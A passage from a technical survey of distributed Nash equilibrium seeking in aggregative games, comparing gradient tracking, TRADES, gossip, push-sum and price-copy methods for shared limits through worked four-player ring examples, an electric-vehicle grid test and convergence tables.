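The second line holds because each column of W sums to one and, by assumption, Σv_j = Σx_i. So the mean estimate equals the true average in every round, even when no single player's estimate does, and averaging only has to remove the differences between the players' estimates.

Simpler schemes miss the equilibrium. If the players leave out the third step, their estimates settle on the average of their starting actions. In the four-player game, players who start at zero would keep responding to an average of 0 and end up at (4, 5, 7, 8). If they average only the actions they can see, the mistake that pulled player 3 away from the equilibrium earlier, they end up at (0.75, 1.75, 2.25, 3.25) on the ring. These actions have the correct average of 2, but each player has optimised against the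 wrong price.

The conservation property also preserves any error in the total, because the method cannot detect it. If player 1 starts with an estimate that is 4 too high, the mean estimate stays 1 too high forever, and the average action settles at 1.33 instead of 2. A false message can cause the same kind of error.

### The four-player game on a ring

With a step of ¼, each player replaces x_i with ½x_i − v̂_i + ¼b_i, which is the coordinator-based update with v̂_i in place of the broadcast average. The first round is the same in both designs because all players start at zero and every estimate of the average is correct.

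| Round | Actions with a coordinator | Actions on the ring | Mean action, both designs | Averages used on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2.5, 3.5, 4) | (2, 2.5, 3.5, 4) | 3 | 0 for everyone |
| 2 | (0, 0.75, 2.25, 3) | (0.375, 1.125, 1.875, 2.625) | 1.5 | 2.625, 2.625, 3.375, 3.375 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.375, 3.125, 4) | (0.875, 1.75, 2.75, 3.625) | 2.25 | 1.3125, 1.3125, 1.6875, 1.6875 |

In round 2 the true average is 3. Players 1 and 2 underestimate it, so they see a price that is too low and cut back too little, while players 3 and 4 overestimate it and cut back too much. At the end of the round, after adding their own changes, the players hold the estimates (1, 1.25, 1.75, 2). These differ, but their mean is 1.5, exactly the new average.

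The mean action matches the mean in the coordinator-based design in every round because all four players react to the average with the same strength, so their errors cancel. If some players reacted more strongly than others, or the price were not linear, the mean actions in the two designs would differ too.

The ring reaches (0, 1, 3, 4), but more slowly. The error eventually shrinks by about 19% per round, compared with 50% under a coordinator.

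### From shrinking steps to constant ones

Koshal and colleagues prove convergence only for step sizes γ_k that shrink over time. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the players can reach the equilibrium from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum. The choice γ_k = 1/k satisfies both conditions.

The steps shrink because the estimates lag behind the actual aggregate. Averaging reduces existing disagreement between the estimates geometrically, but each new action adds more, in proportion to the step size. As the steps shrink, so does the disagreement, and the total error it causes over the whole run is finite.

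In return, the theorem's assumptions about the game and the network are mild. F must be strictly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) is positive whenever x and y differ. This is weaker than strong monotonicity. Each player's slope must be Lipschitz in the aggregate, and each player's permitted actions must form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the four-player game would need limits on its actions, say from −10 to 10. The graph may change every round, as long as the links that appear over any Q consecutive rounds together connect all the players.

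Shrinking steps converge slowly, though. If the players in the four-player game use a step of ¼ in the first round, ⅛ in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on, the error after k rounds eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds in total. Larger initial steps improve this rate but make the players overshoot in the early rounds.

The general bounds are too loose to help choose better steps. If the graph is connected in every round, the bound that Koshal and colleagues use for averaging is multiplied by 1 − δ/(4N²) each round, where N is the number of players and δ is the smallest positive weight. On the ring this factor is 0.996, while the actual factor is ½.

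Shrinking steps are not always necessary. Once the players are at the equilibrium and all their estimates are correct, nobody moves, even if the step size is constant. On the ring, any constant step below ⅓ works, which is the same limit as with a coordinator. The hard part was proving that constant steps work for a whole class of games.

*Distributed Nash equilibrium seeking for aggregative games via a small-gain approach* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2019) proves exponential convergence with constant parameters for a continuous-time method, in which actions and estimates change smoothly instead of in rounds. The proof treats the actions and the estimates as two systems that disturb each other. Each system converges exponentially on its own, and the pair also converges if neither amplifies the other's disturbance too much.

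Their result gives explicit limits on α, which sets the size of the gradient step, and β, which sets how fast the players mix their estimates. In the four-player game, α must be below 1/9. At α = 1/18, with ring weights of ¼, the formula requires β above 22, although any positive β works for this game. The formula is therefore safe but very cautious. Like the coordinator-based limits, it depends on constants of the whole game, and it also depends on a constant of the graph.

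### TRADES and its two time scales

Carnevale and colleagues prove a comparable result for a method that runs in rounds, as real messages do. They call it TRADES, for "tracking aggregative distributed equilibrium seeking". Instead of an estimate of the average, player i stores z_i, an estimate of the gap between the average and its own action. Each z_i starts at zero. When the aggregate is the plain average, the two update lines are

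x_i^new = x_i + δ(P_i[x_i − γF_i(x_i, x_i + z_i)] − x_i)

z_i^new = Σ_j w_ij(z_j + x_j) − x_i.

In the first line, P_i maps a point to the nearest permitted action. The player computes an ordinary gradient step with step size γ, then moves only a fraction δ of the way there. In the second line, it averages its neighbours' estimates x_j + z_j with its own and subtracts its current action.

This is the same tracking update in different variables. Adding x_i^new to both sides of the second line gives s_i^new = Σ_j w_ij s_j + x_i^new − x_i, where s_i = x_i + z_i is player i's estimate of the average. TRADES differs in substance from the method of Koshal and colleagues only in using the fraction δ and in having each player take its gradient step with its own estimate s_i, before averaging it with its neighbours' latest estimates.

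The fraction δ separates two time scales. The estimates are the fast part, since averaging reduces disagreement at a rate that doesn't depend on δ. The actions are the slow part, because a small δ makes them change little between rounds. Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking-Based Distributed Equilibrium Seeking for Aggregative Games*, use this separation to divide the convergence proof into manageable pieces:

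- Freeze the actions. The estimates then converge to the true average geometrically, as in the first table above.
- Pretend the estimates are always exact. The actions then follow an ordinary gradient method, which converges because F is strongly monotone.
- Put the two back together. If δ is small enough, the actions move so little per round that the estimates stay close to the truth, and the combined system converges as well.

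In the four-player game on the ring, TRADES with γ = ¼ needs damping to converge. Without it (δ = 1), players 1 and 3 swing against players 2 and 4, and the swings eventually grow by 28% per round. Any δ below 0.8 prevents this growth, and at δ = ½ the error eventually shrinks by about 11% per round. The original tracking update converges at a full step of ¼ because the players average before they act, and on this ring one round of averaging eliminates the alternating pattern.

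The theorem guarantees linear convergence, which confusingly means that the error is below a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor each round. It requires:

- a closed and convex set of permitted actions for each player, which may be unbounded
- continuously differentiable costs
- a strongly monotone F, with slopes and contributions to the aggregate that are Lipschitz
- a fixed graph in which messages can get from any player to any other, possibly over one-way links
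- a doubly stochastic W
- starting values z_i that sum to zero.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable values of γ and δ exist, so users still have to find them in practice. TRADES is faster than the older method and allows unbounded actions and one-way links, but unlike the older method, it needs strong monotonicity and a graph that doesn't change.

*Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information* (Bianchi, 2023) develops methods in which each player solves a small optimisation problem every round instead of taking a gradient step. It reports that these methods need less communication and computation than known gradient methods. Carnevale and colleagues found the gradient approach lighter to compute in their own simulations, but added that this depends on the case. Both findings can hold, because a gradient step takes little computation when the nearest permitted action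 is easy to find, but a method that does more work per round can still take less computation overall if it needs far fewer rounds.

### A test on a power grid

Carnevale and colleagues tested TRADES on a simulated fleet of 321 electric cars, connected to a model of a real distribution network in Portugal with 94 nodes, or buses. A car's charger draws power to charge the battery, and can also inject or absorb reactive power, which doesn't charge the battery but shifts the local voltage. Each car plans its charging and reactive power for the next 24 hours. It pays the hourly electricity price and a fee that grows as voltages deviate from their nominal level, and it must reach its charging target without exceeding its charger's 7 kVA capacity.

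The aggregate in this game is the list of voltages at every bus in every hour, which is not an average of the actions because the same charger affects different buses differently. TRADES therefore lets each player contribute a function φ_i(x_i) to the average instead of x_i itself. Koshal and colleagues had already given the same extension for their update, in which each player starts its estimate at its own contribution and adds the change in that contribution each round, although Carnevale and colleagues present this flexibility as a distinguishing feature of TRADES.

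With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the actions converged to the equilibrium and the cars' estimates converged to the true voltages. Between midnight and 1 a.m., when the cars did most of their charging, the voltages were closer to their nominal level than under the base load alone. The chargers gave the most support near two heavily loaded buses.

The simulation, however, is an easy test of talking only to neighbours. Carnevale and colleagues included each possible link with probability 0.7, so a car received messages from about 224 of the 320 others. Information spreads very fast in such a dense graph, and a sparse one would be a harder test. The messages are also large, since 94 buses over 24 hours make 2,256 voltages to estimate.

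### Two players at a time

All the methods so far that run in rounds need every player to update at the same time, but gossip methods do not. In the version by Koshal and colleagues, each player wakes at random times and contacts one neighbour. Both players replace their estimates with the average of the two, then each takes a gradient step and adds the resulting change in its action to its estimate, while the other players do nothing.

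Suppose players 1 and 4 are the first to talk after round 1 on the ring, when the actions and estimates are both (2, 2.5, 3.5, 4). They average their estimates to get 3. With a step of ¼, player 1 moves to 0 and player 4 to 3, and their estimates become 1 and 2. The actions and the estimates now both sum to 9, so gossip also keeps the two sums equal.

The players don't share a clock, so each sets its own step size, equal to one divided by the number of updates it has made so far. Koshal and colleagues prove that the actions converge to the equilibrium with probability one if the graph is fixed and connected, with two-way links, and the game meets the same conditions as before.

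With constant steps, the players are only guaranteed to end up near the equilibrium. When F is strongly monotone and everyone uses the same step, the bound on the expected squared distance from the equilibrium is proportional to that step. The bound may well be pessimistic, because the proof allows for slopes of the maximum size everywhere, whereas the actual slopes fall to zero at an equilibrium where no limits bind.

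The bound also depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1. Each exchange reduces the expected squared disagreement between the estimates to at most λ times its previous value, so gossip mixes the estimates faster when λ is small. One remark in the paper reverses this, contradicting the paper's own inequality. On the ring, if all links are equally likely, λ is ¾.

### One-way and switching links

It is easy to make the columns sum to one when links work both ways, because two neighbours can give each other the same weight. With one-way links, a player may not know how much weight its listeners give it. Liang and colleagues therefore assume the graph is weight-balanced, meaning each player's total incoming weight equals its total outgoing weight. Carnevale and colleagues likewise assume a doubly stochastic W.

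Push-sum works on graphs without this balance. Each player splits its number among itself and the players it sends to, which preserves the total. Suppose player 1 sends to players 2 and 3, player 2 to player 3, player 3 to player 4, and player 4 to player 1. If they start from (0, 1, 3, 4) and keep splitting equally, they end up holding about 1.85, 1.23, 2.46 and 2.46. The sum is still 8, but the players hold unequal shares of it. To correct for this, each player also keeps a counter that starts at 1 and is split in the same way. The counters end up at about 0.92, 0.62, 1.23 and 1.23, and dividing the number by the counter gives every player the average, exactly 2. *Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibria Learning for Online Stochastic Aggregative Games* (2025) uses push-sum to handle unbalanced graphs that change over time.

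Distributed optimisation, where players cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs, has another solution. *On the Linear Speedup of the Push-Pull Method for Decentralized Optimization* (2025) explains that the Push-Pull method uses two matrices. One has rows that sum to one and brings the players' variables into agreement, and the other has columns that sum to one and preserves the average gradient. With the column matrix alone, each player gets the correct total multiplied by a factor specific to that player. This factor is harmless in optimisation because the players seek the point where the total gradient is zero. In an aggregative game, a player needs the actual value of the average to know its price, so it also has to remove the factor.

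*Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a linearly convergent method for aggregative games on unbalanced directed networks. Players exchange several rounds of messages for each gradient step, which reduces the number of gradient computations.

The links can also change from round to round. Suppose that on the ring only links 1–2 and 3–4 work in odd rounds, only 2–3 and 4–1 work in even rounds, and each linked pair replaces its two estimates with their mean. The estimates (0, 1, 3, 4) become (0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5) and then (2, 2, 2, 2). Every player has the exact average after two rounds, even though the graph is not connected in any single round.

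*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games* covers such networks in continuous time, with one-way links and limits on each player's actions. The network may be disconnected at every instant, provided that the links that appear within any window of a fixed length together connect the players, and that the weights balance at all times. Koshal and colleagues already allowed similar interruptions with two-way links and shrinking steps. The newer method converges exponentially with fixed parameters. Player i updates its estimate s_i and a correction v_i at the rates

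ds_i/dt = −α(s_i − x_i) − β Σ_j a_ij(s_i − s_j) − v_i

dv_i/dt = αβ Σ_j a_ij(s_i − s_j),

where a_ij is the weight of the link from j to i at that moment. The first term pulls the estimate towards the player's own action, the second pulls it towards the neighbours' estimates, and v_i learns to cancel the difference between the player's own action and the average.

Unlike ordinary tracking, this design lets the estimates s_i start anywhere, because the first term makes any error in their mean decay at rate α. Only the corrections v_i must sum to zero at the start, because an error in that sum would persist.

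| Method | Time | Condition on F | Network | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koshal and colleagues, all players at once | Rounds | Strictly monotone | Two-way links, may switch | To the equilibrium, no rate proved |
| Koshal and colleagues, gossip | Random pairs | Strictly monotone | Two-way links, fixed | With probability one |
| Liang and colleagues | Continuous | Strongly monotone | One-way links, balanced, fixed | Exponential |
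| TRADES | Rounds | Strongly monotone | One-way links, doubly stochastic, fixed | Linear |
| *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games* | Continuous | Strongly monotone | One-way links, balanced, may switch | Exponential |

### One aggregate or every rival's action

In a general game, a player's cost can depend on each rival's action separately, so the average action isn't enough to calculate that cost. As Bianchi explains, fully distributed methods for such games generally require every player to keep and exchange estimates of all the other players' actions. These methods also work for aggregative games, since a player that knows all the actions can average them, but the memory they need grows with the number of players.

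*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games* compares tracking the aggregate with estimating every player's action. With N players whose actions each have length n, tracking the aggregate takes 3Nn variables across the whole system, while estimating every action takes Nn + N²n. The four-player game needs 12 variables with the first method and 20 with the second. For 100 cars that each plan 24 time slots, the totals are 7,200 and 242,400, and each message carries 48 numbers with the first method and 2,400 with the second.

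On directed graphs, estimating every action has an advantage over estimating only the aggregate. If all the players agree on a complete list of actions, the list must be correct, because each player's own entry is its actual action, whereas they can all agree on a wrong aggregate without knowing it. Methods that estimate every action therefore don't need the columns of W to sum to one. *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Non-doubly Stochastic Communication Weight Matrix* (2016) gives a gossip method of this kind for one-way links, and Bianchi develops linearly convergent ones for directed graphs where only the rows of W sum to one.

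Players also need less memory when each is affected by only a few others. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs* (2016), each player estimates only the actions that affect its own cost. This doesn't help in an aggregative game like car charging, where everyone affects everyone, so players there have to save memory by estimating the aggregate instead of individual actions.

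Tracking the aggregate saves memory only when it has fewer entries than the full list of players' plans. In the voltage simulation, the aggregate has 2,256 entries and each car's plan has 48. The full list of plans for 321 cars has 15,408 entries, so tracking the voltages takes less memory. With fewer than 47 cars, the list of plans would be shorter, but each car would then also need to know how every other charger affects the grid.

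## How are shared limits enforced when nobody sets a common price?

Tracking gives each player a usable estimate of the average action, which is enough when players have only their own limits. With a shared limit, such as a line that can carry 4 units for the four players, each player also needs the common price. A coordinator sets that price from the total violation of the limit, but no player on a ring can see that total.

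In the four-player game, a player that knew the line's capacity could calculate the violation from its estimate of the average. This doesn't work in general, because a unit of action may use different amounts of the shared resource for different players, and player i knows only its own usage per unit, A_i, and its own share of the limit, c_i.

One shortcut is for each player to enforce its own share of the limit. Suppose four players are each allotted 1 of 4 units, and each raises a private price whenever it draws more than that. The players then end up at (1, 1, 1, 1), where each faces a different price, and a different allotment would change the outcome.

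### Why price copies can agree

Belgioioso, Nedić and Grammatico (2019), in *Distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in aggregative games on time-varying networks*, give each player its own copy of the price, λ_i. They start with an idealised version in which every player can see three averages: the average action x̄, the average price copy λ̄ and the average reflected violation d̄ (the coordinator's measure of how far the players exceed the limit). Player i changes its copy to

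λ_i + τ_i(d̄ + λ̄ − λ_i),

or to zero if that would be negative, where τ_i is its price step. The d̄ term raises the price when the players exceed the limit, and the rest pulls the copy towards the average copy.

If the updates come to rest, each λ_i equals the larger of zero and d̄ + λ̄. That number is the same for every player, so the copies are all equal at that point, though they may differ before it. Therefore either d̄ is zero, or the price is zero and the players are below the limit. Together with the players' own conditions, this defines a variational equilibrium.

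### One round of the algorithm

The full algorithm replaces the three averages with tracked estimates. Player i keeps σ_i as its estimate of x̄, y_i as its estimate of d̄ and z_i as its estimate of λ̄. In each round:

1. It averages its neighbours' three estimates with its own, using the mixing matrix W, to get σ̂_i, ŷ_i and ẑ_i.
2. It computes a trial action x̃_i, the permitted action nearest to x_i − γ_i(F_i(x_i, σ̂_i) + A_i ẑ_i).
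3. It computes its own part of the reflected violation, d_i = 2A_i x̃_i − A_i x_i − c_i, and adds the change in d_i since the last round to ŷ_i. The result is its new y_i.
4. It computes a trial price λ̃_i = λ_i + τ_i(y_i + ẑ_i − λ_i), or zero if that is negative.
5. It moves a fraction r_k of the way from its old action and price copy to the trial values. (The paper writes γ^k for this fraction.)
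6. It adds the change in its action to σ̂_i and the change in its price copy to ẑ_i, which gives the new σ_i and z_i.

Suppose the four players on the ring have settled at (0, 1, 3, 4), with correct estimates of the average action, when the line's capacity drops to 4. All prices are zero, each player's share is 1, and r_k is 1 for now. The published step-size rule allows γ_i = τ_i = ⅕.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Average |
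|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw above own share | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 1: violation estimate y_i | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Round 1: price copy λ_i | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Round 2: price the player responds to, ẑ_i | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.2 |
| Round 2: action x_i | −0.025 | 0.975 | 2.945 | 3.945 | 1.96 |
| Round 2: violation estimate y_i | 0.575 | 0.575 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 0.92 |
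| Round 2: price copy λ_i | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.384 |

Players 1 and 2 underestimate the overload at first, so they charge themselves too little, while players 3 and 4 charge themselves too much. The averages in the last column are the same as if everyone had perfect information, because tracking preserves all three averages and the four players react to them equally strongly. If r_k stays at 1, every copy is within 1% of the equilibrium price of 6 after 142 rounds. The coordinator needed 59 rounds in the same example because its step-size rule allowed a price step of ½ instead of ⅕.

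### Moving only part of the way

The convergence proof requires fractions r_k that never increase and that meet the same two conditions as the step sizes of Koshal and colleagues, such as r_k = (k + 1)^(−b) with b above ½ and at most 1, counting rounds from k = 0. It therefore doesn't cover the constant choice r_k = 1.

The proof compares each round with an exact one. Let ω stand for all the actions and price copies together, and let R(ω) be the trial point that the players would compute if they knew the three averages. The actual round is then

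ω_new = ω + r_k(R(ω) + e_k − ω),

where e_k is the error caused by wrong estimates. With suitable step sizes, R never moves two points further apart (in a suitable measure of distance), and the points that it leaves unchanged are the variational equilibria with equal price copies. A standard theorem says that such an iteration still converges if the errors r_k‖e_k‖ have a finite sum and the fractions don't shrink too fast.

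It remains to bound the errors. Each player moves only a fraction r_k of a full step, and disagreement between the estimates shrinks along with these moves, as it does with shrinking steps in plain tracking. The error e_k is therefore roughly proportional to r_k, so r_k‖e_k‖ is roughly proportional to r_k², which has a finite sum. Reducing r_k both makes the estimates more accurate and lessens the effect of any remaining error.

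This makes the method slower. In the four-player example, r_k = (k + 1)^(−0.51) increases the number of rounds from 142 to about 6,000. With r_k = 1/(k + 1), which the theorem also allows, the players would need more than 10⁶⁰ rounds. An exponent b close to ½ is therefore the better choice.

### Keeping the prices bounded

The error bound also assumes that the price copies stay below some fixed number in every round. The players' actions stay bounded because the theorem assumes that each player's permitted actions form a bounded set, but prices have no such restriction. The assumption about prices is awkward because it concerns the algorithm's behavior rather than a property of the game that someone could check beforehand.

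Belgioioso and colleagues point to a remedy from distributed optimisation: cap each player's copy of the price at a number above every possible equilibrium price. Such a number exists if some permitted list of actions meets the shared limit with room to spare. Suppose the four players' actions must lie between −10 and 10. If everyone draws zero, the line has 4 units of spare capacity. Monotonicity of F then implies that the equilibrium price is at most a quarter of 8x_1 + 10x_2 + 14x_3 + 16x_4 at the equilibrium. For permitted actions that total 4, this sum is at most 160, so a cap of 40 is safe.

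The true price is 6, so the cap is loose, but it doesn't need to be accurate. Computing the cap requires all four values of b, which no single player has, so in practice the players would have to agree on a generous guess.

### A test with 20 firms

Belgioioso and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Cournot game with 20 firms and 10 markets. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sell in each market. The shared limits require total production in each market to be at least the demand, which is drawn at random between 90 and 100, and at most the capacity, which is between one and two times demand. In every round, the firms communicate over a new random network in which each has four neighbours. A firm's message contains 60 numbers, 20 for each of the three estimates.

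The paper compares the distributed algorithm, run with r_k = k^(−0.51) and with r_k = 1, to the coordinator-based algorithm. The plots show that the coordinator-based algorithm converged faster, but the paper gives no convergence rates. The distributed algorithm also converged with r_k = 1, both in this comparison and in the four-player example on the ring. The theorem doesn't cover r_k = 1, and the paper leaves open whether the algorithm always converges with it.

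### Averaging many times before each update

In *A distributed algorithm for almost-Nash equilibria of average aggregative games*, Parise, Gentile and Lygeros (2020) keep the step size constant and make the estimates more accurate instead. The players choose a number ν in advance. They average their prices with their neighbours ν times before each action update, and their actions ν times before each price update, so each iteration takes 2ν rounds of messages.

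After ν rounds of averaging, player i holds a local average of all the actions, weighted by row i of W^ν. The proof uses a slightly different game, in which each player responds to its own local average and the shared limit applies to each local average separately. The algorithm converges to the variational equilibrium of that game. This is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, so no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own action. The bound ε falls to zero as ν grows.

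For the four players on the ring, with a line capacity of 4, the outcomes are:

| ν | Final actions | Total draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.08, 0.88, 0.91, 1.71) | 3.58 |
| 5 | (−0.81, 0.16, 1.76, 2.73) | 3.84 |
| 10 | (−0.99, 0.01, 1.99, 2.99) | 3.99 |
| Exact equilibrium | (−1, 0, 2, 3) | 4 |

The final total never exceeds the limit, even when ν is small. Because the columns of W sum to one, the mean of the local averages is the true average, so if every local average meets the limit, the true average does too. However, the approximation leaves some of the line unused and divides the rest differently.

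The theoretical bounds on ν and the step size are very conservative. Parise and colleagues simulated five firms that ship goods to 43 markets connected by roads. Their formulas guarantee convergence for ν of at least 67 and a step size below 4 × 10⁻⁷. The simulations used even values of ν from 2 to 20 and a step size of 0.05, yet still converged. The most that any firm could gain by deviating shrank as ν grew. The method makes most sense where agents can exchange messages easily but changing an action is hard.

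### Constant steps and exact answers

If F is strongly monotone, players can reach the exact equilibrium with constant steps and without long averaging phases. Gadjov and Pavel (2019), in *Single-timescale distributed GNE seeking for aggregative games over networks*, do this without estimating the total violation. Each player compares its own use of the resource with its share, and neighbours with different prices trade parts of their shares. Each player keeps a running total of the differences between its price and its neighbours' prices, and the gap between two neighbours' totals determines how much they trade.

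Having each player enforce only its own share of the limit works if neighbours can trade shares. Each trade moves part of one player's share to a neighbour, so the total limit doesn't change. The traded amounts stop changing when all prices are equal. On the ring, player 1 passes 1.75 units of its share to player 4 and 0.25 to player 2. Player 2 passes 1.25 to player 3, and player 3 passes 0.25 to player 4. The resulting shares are (−1, 0, 2, 3), which equal the players' actions at the variational equilibrium.

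Carnevale and colleagues count two exchanges per iteration for this method, because the price update uses the neighbours' newest running totals. Their own method for shared limits, Primal-Dual TRADES, needs one. Each player tracks the aggregate and the total violation, and averages its copy of the price with its neighbours' copies. The player's charge depends on the estimated violation as well as the accumulated price, so it responds to an overload immediately. The method converges linearly, and Carnevale and colleagues describe it as the first distributed method with that guarantee for games with shared limits.

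The guarantee applies only when players have no limits of their own, which rules out cars with a maximum charging rate. The rows of the matrix A that describes the shared limits must also be linearly independent. An upper and a lower limit on the same total break this condition because one row is the negative of the other, so the theorem doesn't cover the 20-firm Cournot game above.

Carnevale and colleagues ran 25 random trials with 20 players on a ring, comparing Primal-Dual TRADES with three other methods, including Gadjov and Pavel's method and that of Belgioioso and colleagues with a constant fraction of 0.1. Primal-Dual TRADES was the fastest and most accurate. However, the researchers tuned all four methods by hand, and the test game had no individual limits, so the ranking may not carry over to other games.

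| Method | Condition on F | Players' own limits | Network | Exchanges per iteration | Reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgioioso and colleagues | Cocoercive | Bounded sets | Two-way links, may switch | 1 | Exact equilibrium |
| Parise and colleagues | Strongly monotone | Bounded sets | One-way links, doubly stochastic, fixed | 2ν | ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Gadjov and Pavel | Strongly monotone | Bounded sets | Two-way links, fixed | 2 | Exact equilibrium |
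| Primal-Dual TRADES | Strongly monotone | None allowed | One-way links, doubly stochastic, fixed | 1 | Exact equilibrium, linear rate |

More recent work by Li and colleagues also uses price copies with an auxiliary variable, and extends the approach to nonlinear shared limits. For nonlinear limits, the safe step size depends on the region of actions they consider. With linear limits, their method converges from any starting point. *Prescribed-Time Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) concerns convergence by a time fixed in advance.

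### Can the players break the limit before they converge?

Under both designs, the players can exceed the shared limit before they reach equilibrium, because the theorems above guarantee only that they respect it at the end. In the four-player example, the line stays overloaded on the ring while the prices rise, just as it did with a coordinator. This can happen even if the players start well within the limit. If all four start at zero with a price of zero and a step of ⅕, they draw 9.6 units after the first round, with or without a coordinator, because the price has not yet risen.

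Exceeding a shared limit during the computation matters if the players carry out each action as they compute it instead of settling a plan in advance, as when chargers respond to changing conditions during the night. An overloaded power line heats up, and protective equipment may disconnect it, cutting off everyone it feeds.

Even a negotiation has to stop after a finite number of rounds, so the players need a safety margin. If they aim for 3.9 units instead of 4, the total falls below 4 after 115 rounds on the ring with r_k = 1. A coordinator can check the total before anyone acts on the plan, but players on a ring have only their estimates, which can be badly wrong early on. When the capacity drops in the example, player 1 initially estimates the violation at −1, which would mean the line has spare room, when it is actually carrying twice its limit.

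*Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) presents a method that keeps the players within the limit throughout. It sets prices high enough that the load can grow no faster than a constant α times the line's remaining capacity, rather than letting the price build up from past violations. The load therefore can't grow when the line is full.

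A simplified version with one common price shows how this works. If the four players start at the even split (1, 1, 1, 1), the line is full and the price is immediately 6. Players 1 and 2 then reduce their combined draw exactly as fast as players 3 and 4 increase theirs, so the total stays at 4 as the allocation moves in a straight line to (−1, 0, 2, 3).

Meng and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary price-based method in a Cournot game with four firms and three markets. Under the price-based method, the firms broke a limit at the start and gradually returned within it. Under Meng and colleagues' method, they stayed within the limits even when they had to estimate their rivals' actions, because the rule restricts each firm's own movements, which the firm knows exactly.

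The guarantee holds only if the players start within the limit, so it doesn't cover a sudden drop in capacity like the one in the example, although the same rule would make the overload shrink exponentially. The method also runs in continuous time, with each player's price depending on its neighbours' prices at the same instant. Real players exchange messages in rounds, and Meng and colleagues leave extending the method to that case as an open problem.

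## How many more rounds and messages does the distributed method need?

In the four-player game with a step of ¼, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 10 rounds with a coordinator and about 33 on the ring. On a ring of 20 players, it takes about 840 rounds. The network causes the difference, which we can calculate exactly for this game.

### Where the slowdown comes from

Averaging removes some patterns of disagreement faster than others. Suppose players 1 and 2 on the ring hold estimates one unit too high, and players 3 and 4 hold estimates one unit too low. One round of averaging with W halves these errors, from (1, 1, −1, −1) to (½, ½, −½, −½), so ½ is an eigenvalue of W. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The second-largest, w, corresponds to the disagreement that lasts longest in all the networks below,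 and it equals ½ on the four-player ring.

Let e_k be the size of this pattern in the players' action errors after round k, and s_k its size in their estimates. With a step of ¼, the tracking update gives

e_{k+1} = ½e_k − w s_k

s_{k+1} = w s_k + e_{k+1} − e_k = −½e_k.

Together these give e_{k+1} = ½e_k + ½w e_{k−1}. The error therefore eventually shrinks by a fixed factor ρ per round, where ρ is the larger root of

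ρ² − ½ρ − ½w = 0.

For w = ½, the root is 0.809, which matches the 19% reduction per round seen earlier on the ring. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes ln(1000)/−ln(ρ) rounds, or 32.6 on the ring and 10.0 with a coordinator. Running the method from zero takes 29 rounds on the ring, because part of the starting error shrinks faster than the slowest pattern.

### Longer rings

With 20 players on a ring and the same slopes F_i = 2x_i + 4x̄ − b_i, the second-largest eigenvalue rises to about 0.976 and ρ to 0.9918. (Each player has less influence on the average than before, so the private cost must be 0.9x_i² instead of ½x_i² to keep the slopes the same.) Reducing the error a thousandfold then takes 839 rounds, while the coordinator-based method still needs 10. On long rings the number of rounds is close to 2.1N², so 100 players would need about 21,000.

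If actions were fixed, averaging would cut the disagreement a thousandfold in 279 rounds on the 20-player ring. It takes three times as long in the game because players adjust their actions to their estimates. A player whose estimate is one unit too low draws two units too much. To correct this, its estimate must rise by one unit and its action must fall by two, so the gap between them must change by three. Only averaging can change that gap, because the tracking update adds every change in a player's action to its estimate.

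A better step size doesn't help the distributed method much on the 20-player ring. Reducing the step from ¼ to 1/20 raises the number of rounds from 839 to 877, compared with an increase from 10 to 66 with a coordinator.

The order of the players also affects the number of rounds. Suppose there are five players of each of the four types, and all start at zero. If the types alternate around the ring, the run is identical to the four-player one and takes 29 rounds. If players of the same type sit next to each other, it takes 714 rounds, because information about each type has to travel farther around the ring to reach the others.

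### Better-connected networks

On a complete graph, where every player exchanges messages with every other, equal weights of 1/N give everyone the exact average in one round. Then w = 0 and ρ = ½, the same rate as with a coordinator, but each round requires N(N − 1) messages, or 380 for 20 players. Belgioioso and colleagues also note that the idealised version of their method, in which every player sees the true averages, requires all-to-all communication.

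The table compares six ways to connect the 20 players. A message is one number sent from one node to another, so a round with a coordinator takes 40 messages (20 reports and 20 replies). The calculations assume one averaging step per update.

| Network | w | Factor per round | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction | Messages per round | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | – | 0.500 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
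| Complete graph | 0 | 0.500 | 10 | 380 | 3,800 |
| Ring plus links to players four places away | 0.704 | 0.894 | 62 | 80 | 4,960 |
| Star with one player at the hub | 0.950 | 0.983 | 407 | 38 | 15,466 |
| Ring plus links to players two places away | 0.904 | 0.967 | 208 | 80 | 16,640 |
| Ring | 0.976 | 0.992 | 839 | 40 | 33,560 |

The ring uses few messages per round but the most in total, almost nine times as many as the complete graph. Extra links therefore save messages as well as rounds. The number of rounds also depends on where the links go. Two extra links per player cut the rounds to 208 if they connect players two places apart on the ring, and to 62 if they connect players four places apart.

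The star has almost the same links as the coordinator design, yet it needs 40 times as many rounds. A coordinator adds up all the reports and sends back the exact average. When the hub only takes part in ordinary averaging, the columns of W must sum to one, so each outer player can give the hub's estimate a weight of only about 1/20 and keeps 95% of its old estimate every round. If a network has a natural hub, it makes sense to have the hub compute the exact average.

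These totals don't show how long a round lasts or how much traffic the busiest node handles.

### Averaging several times per update

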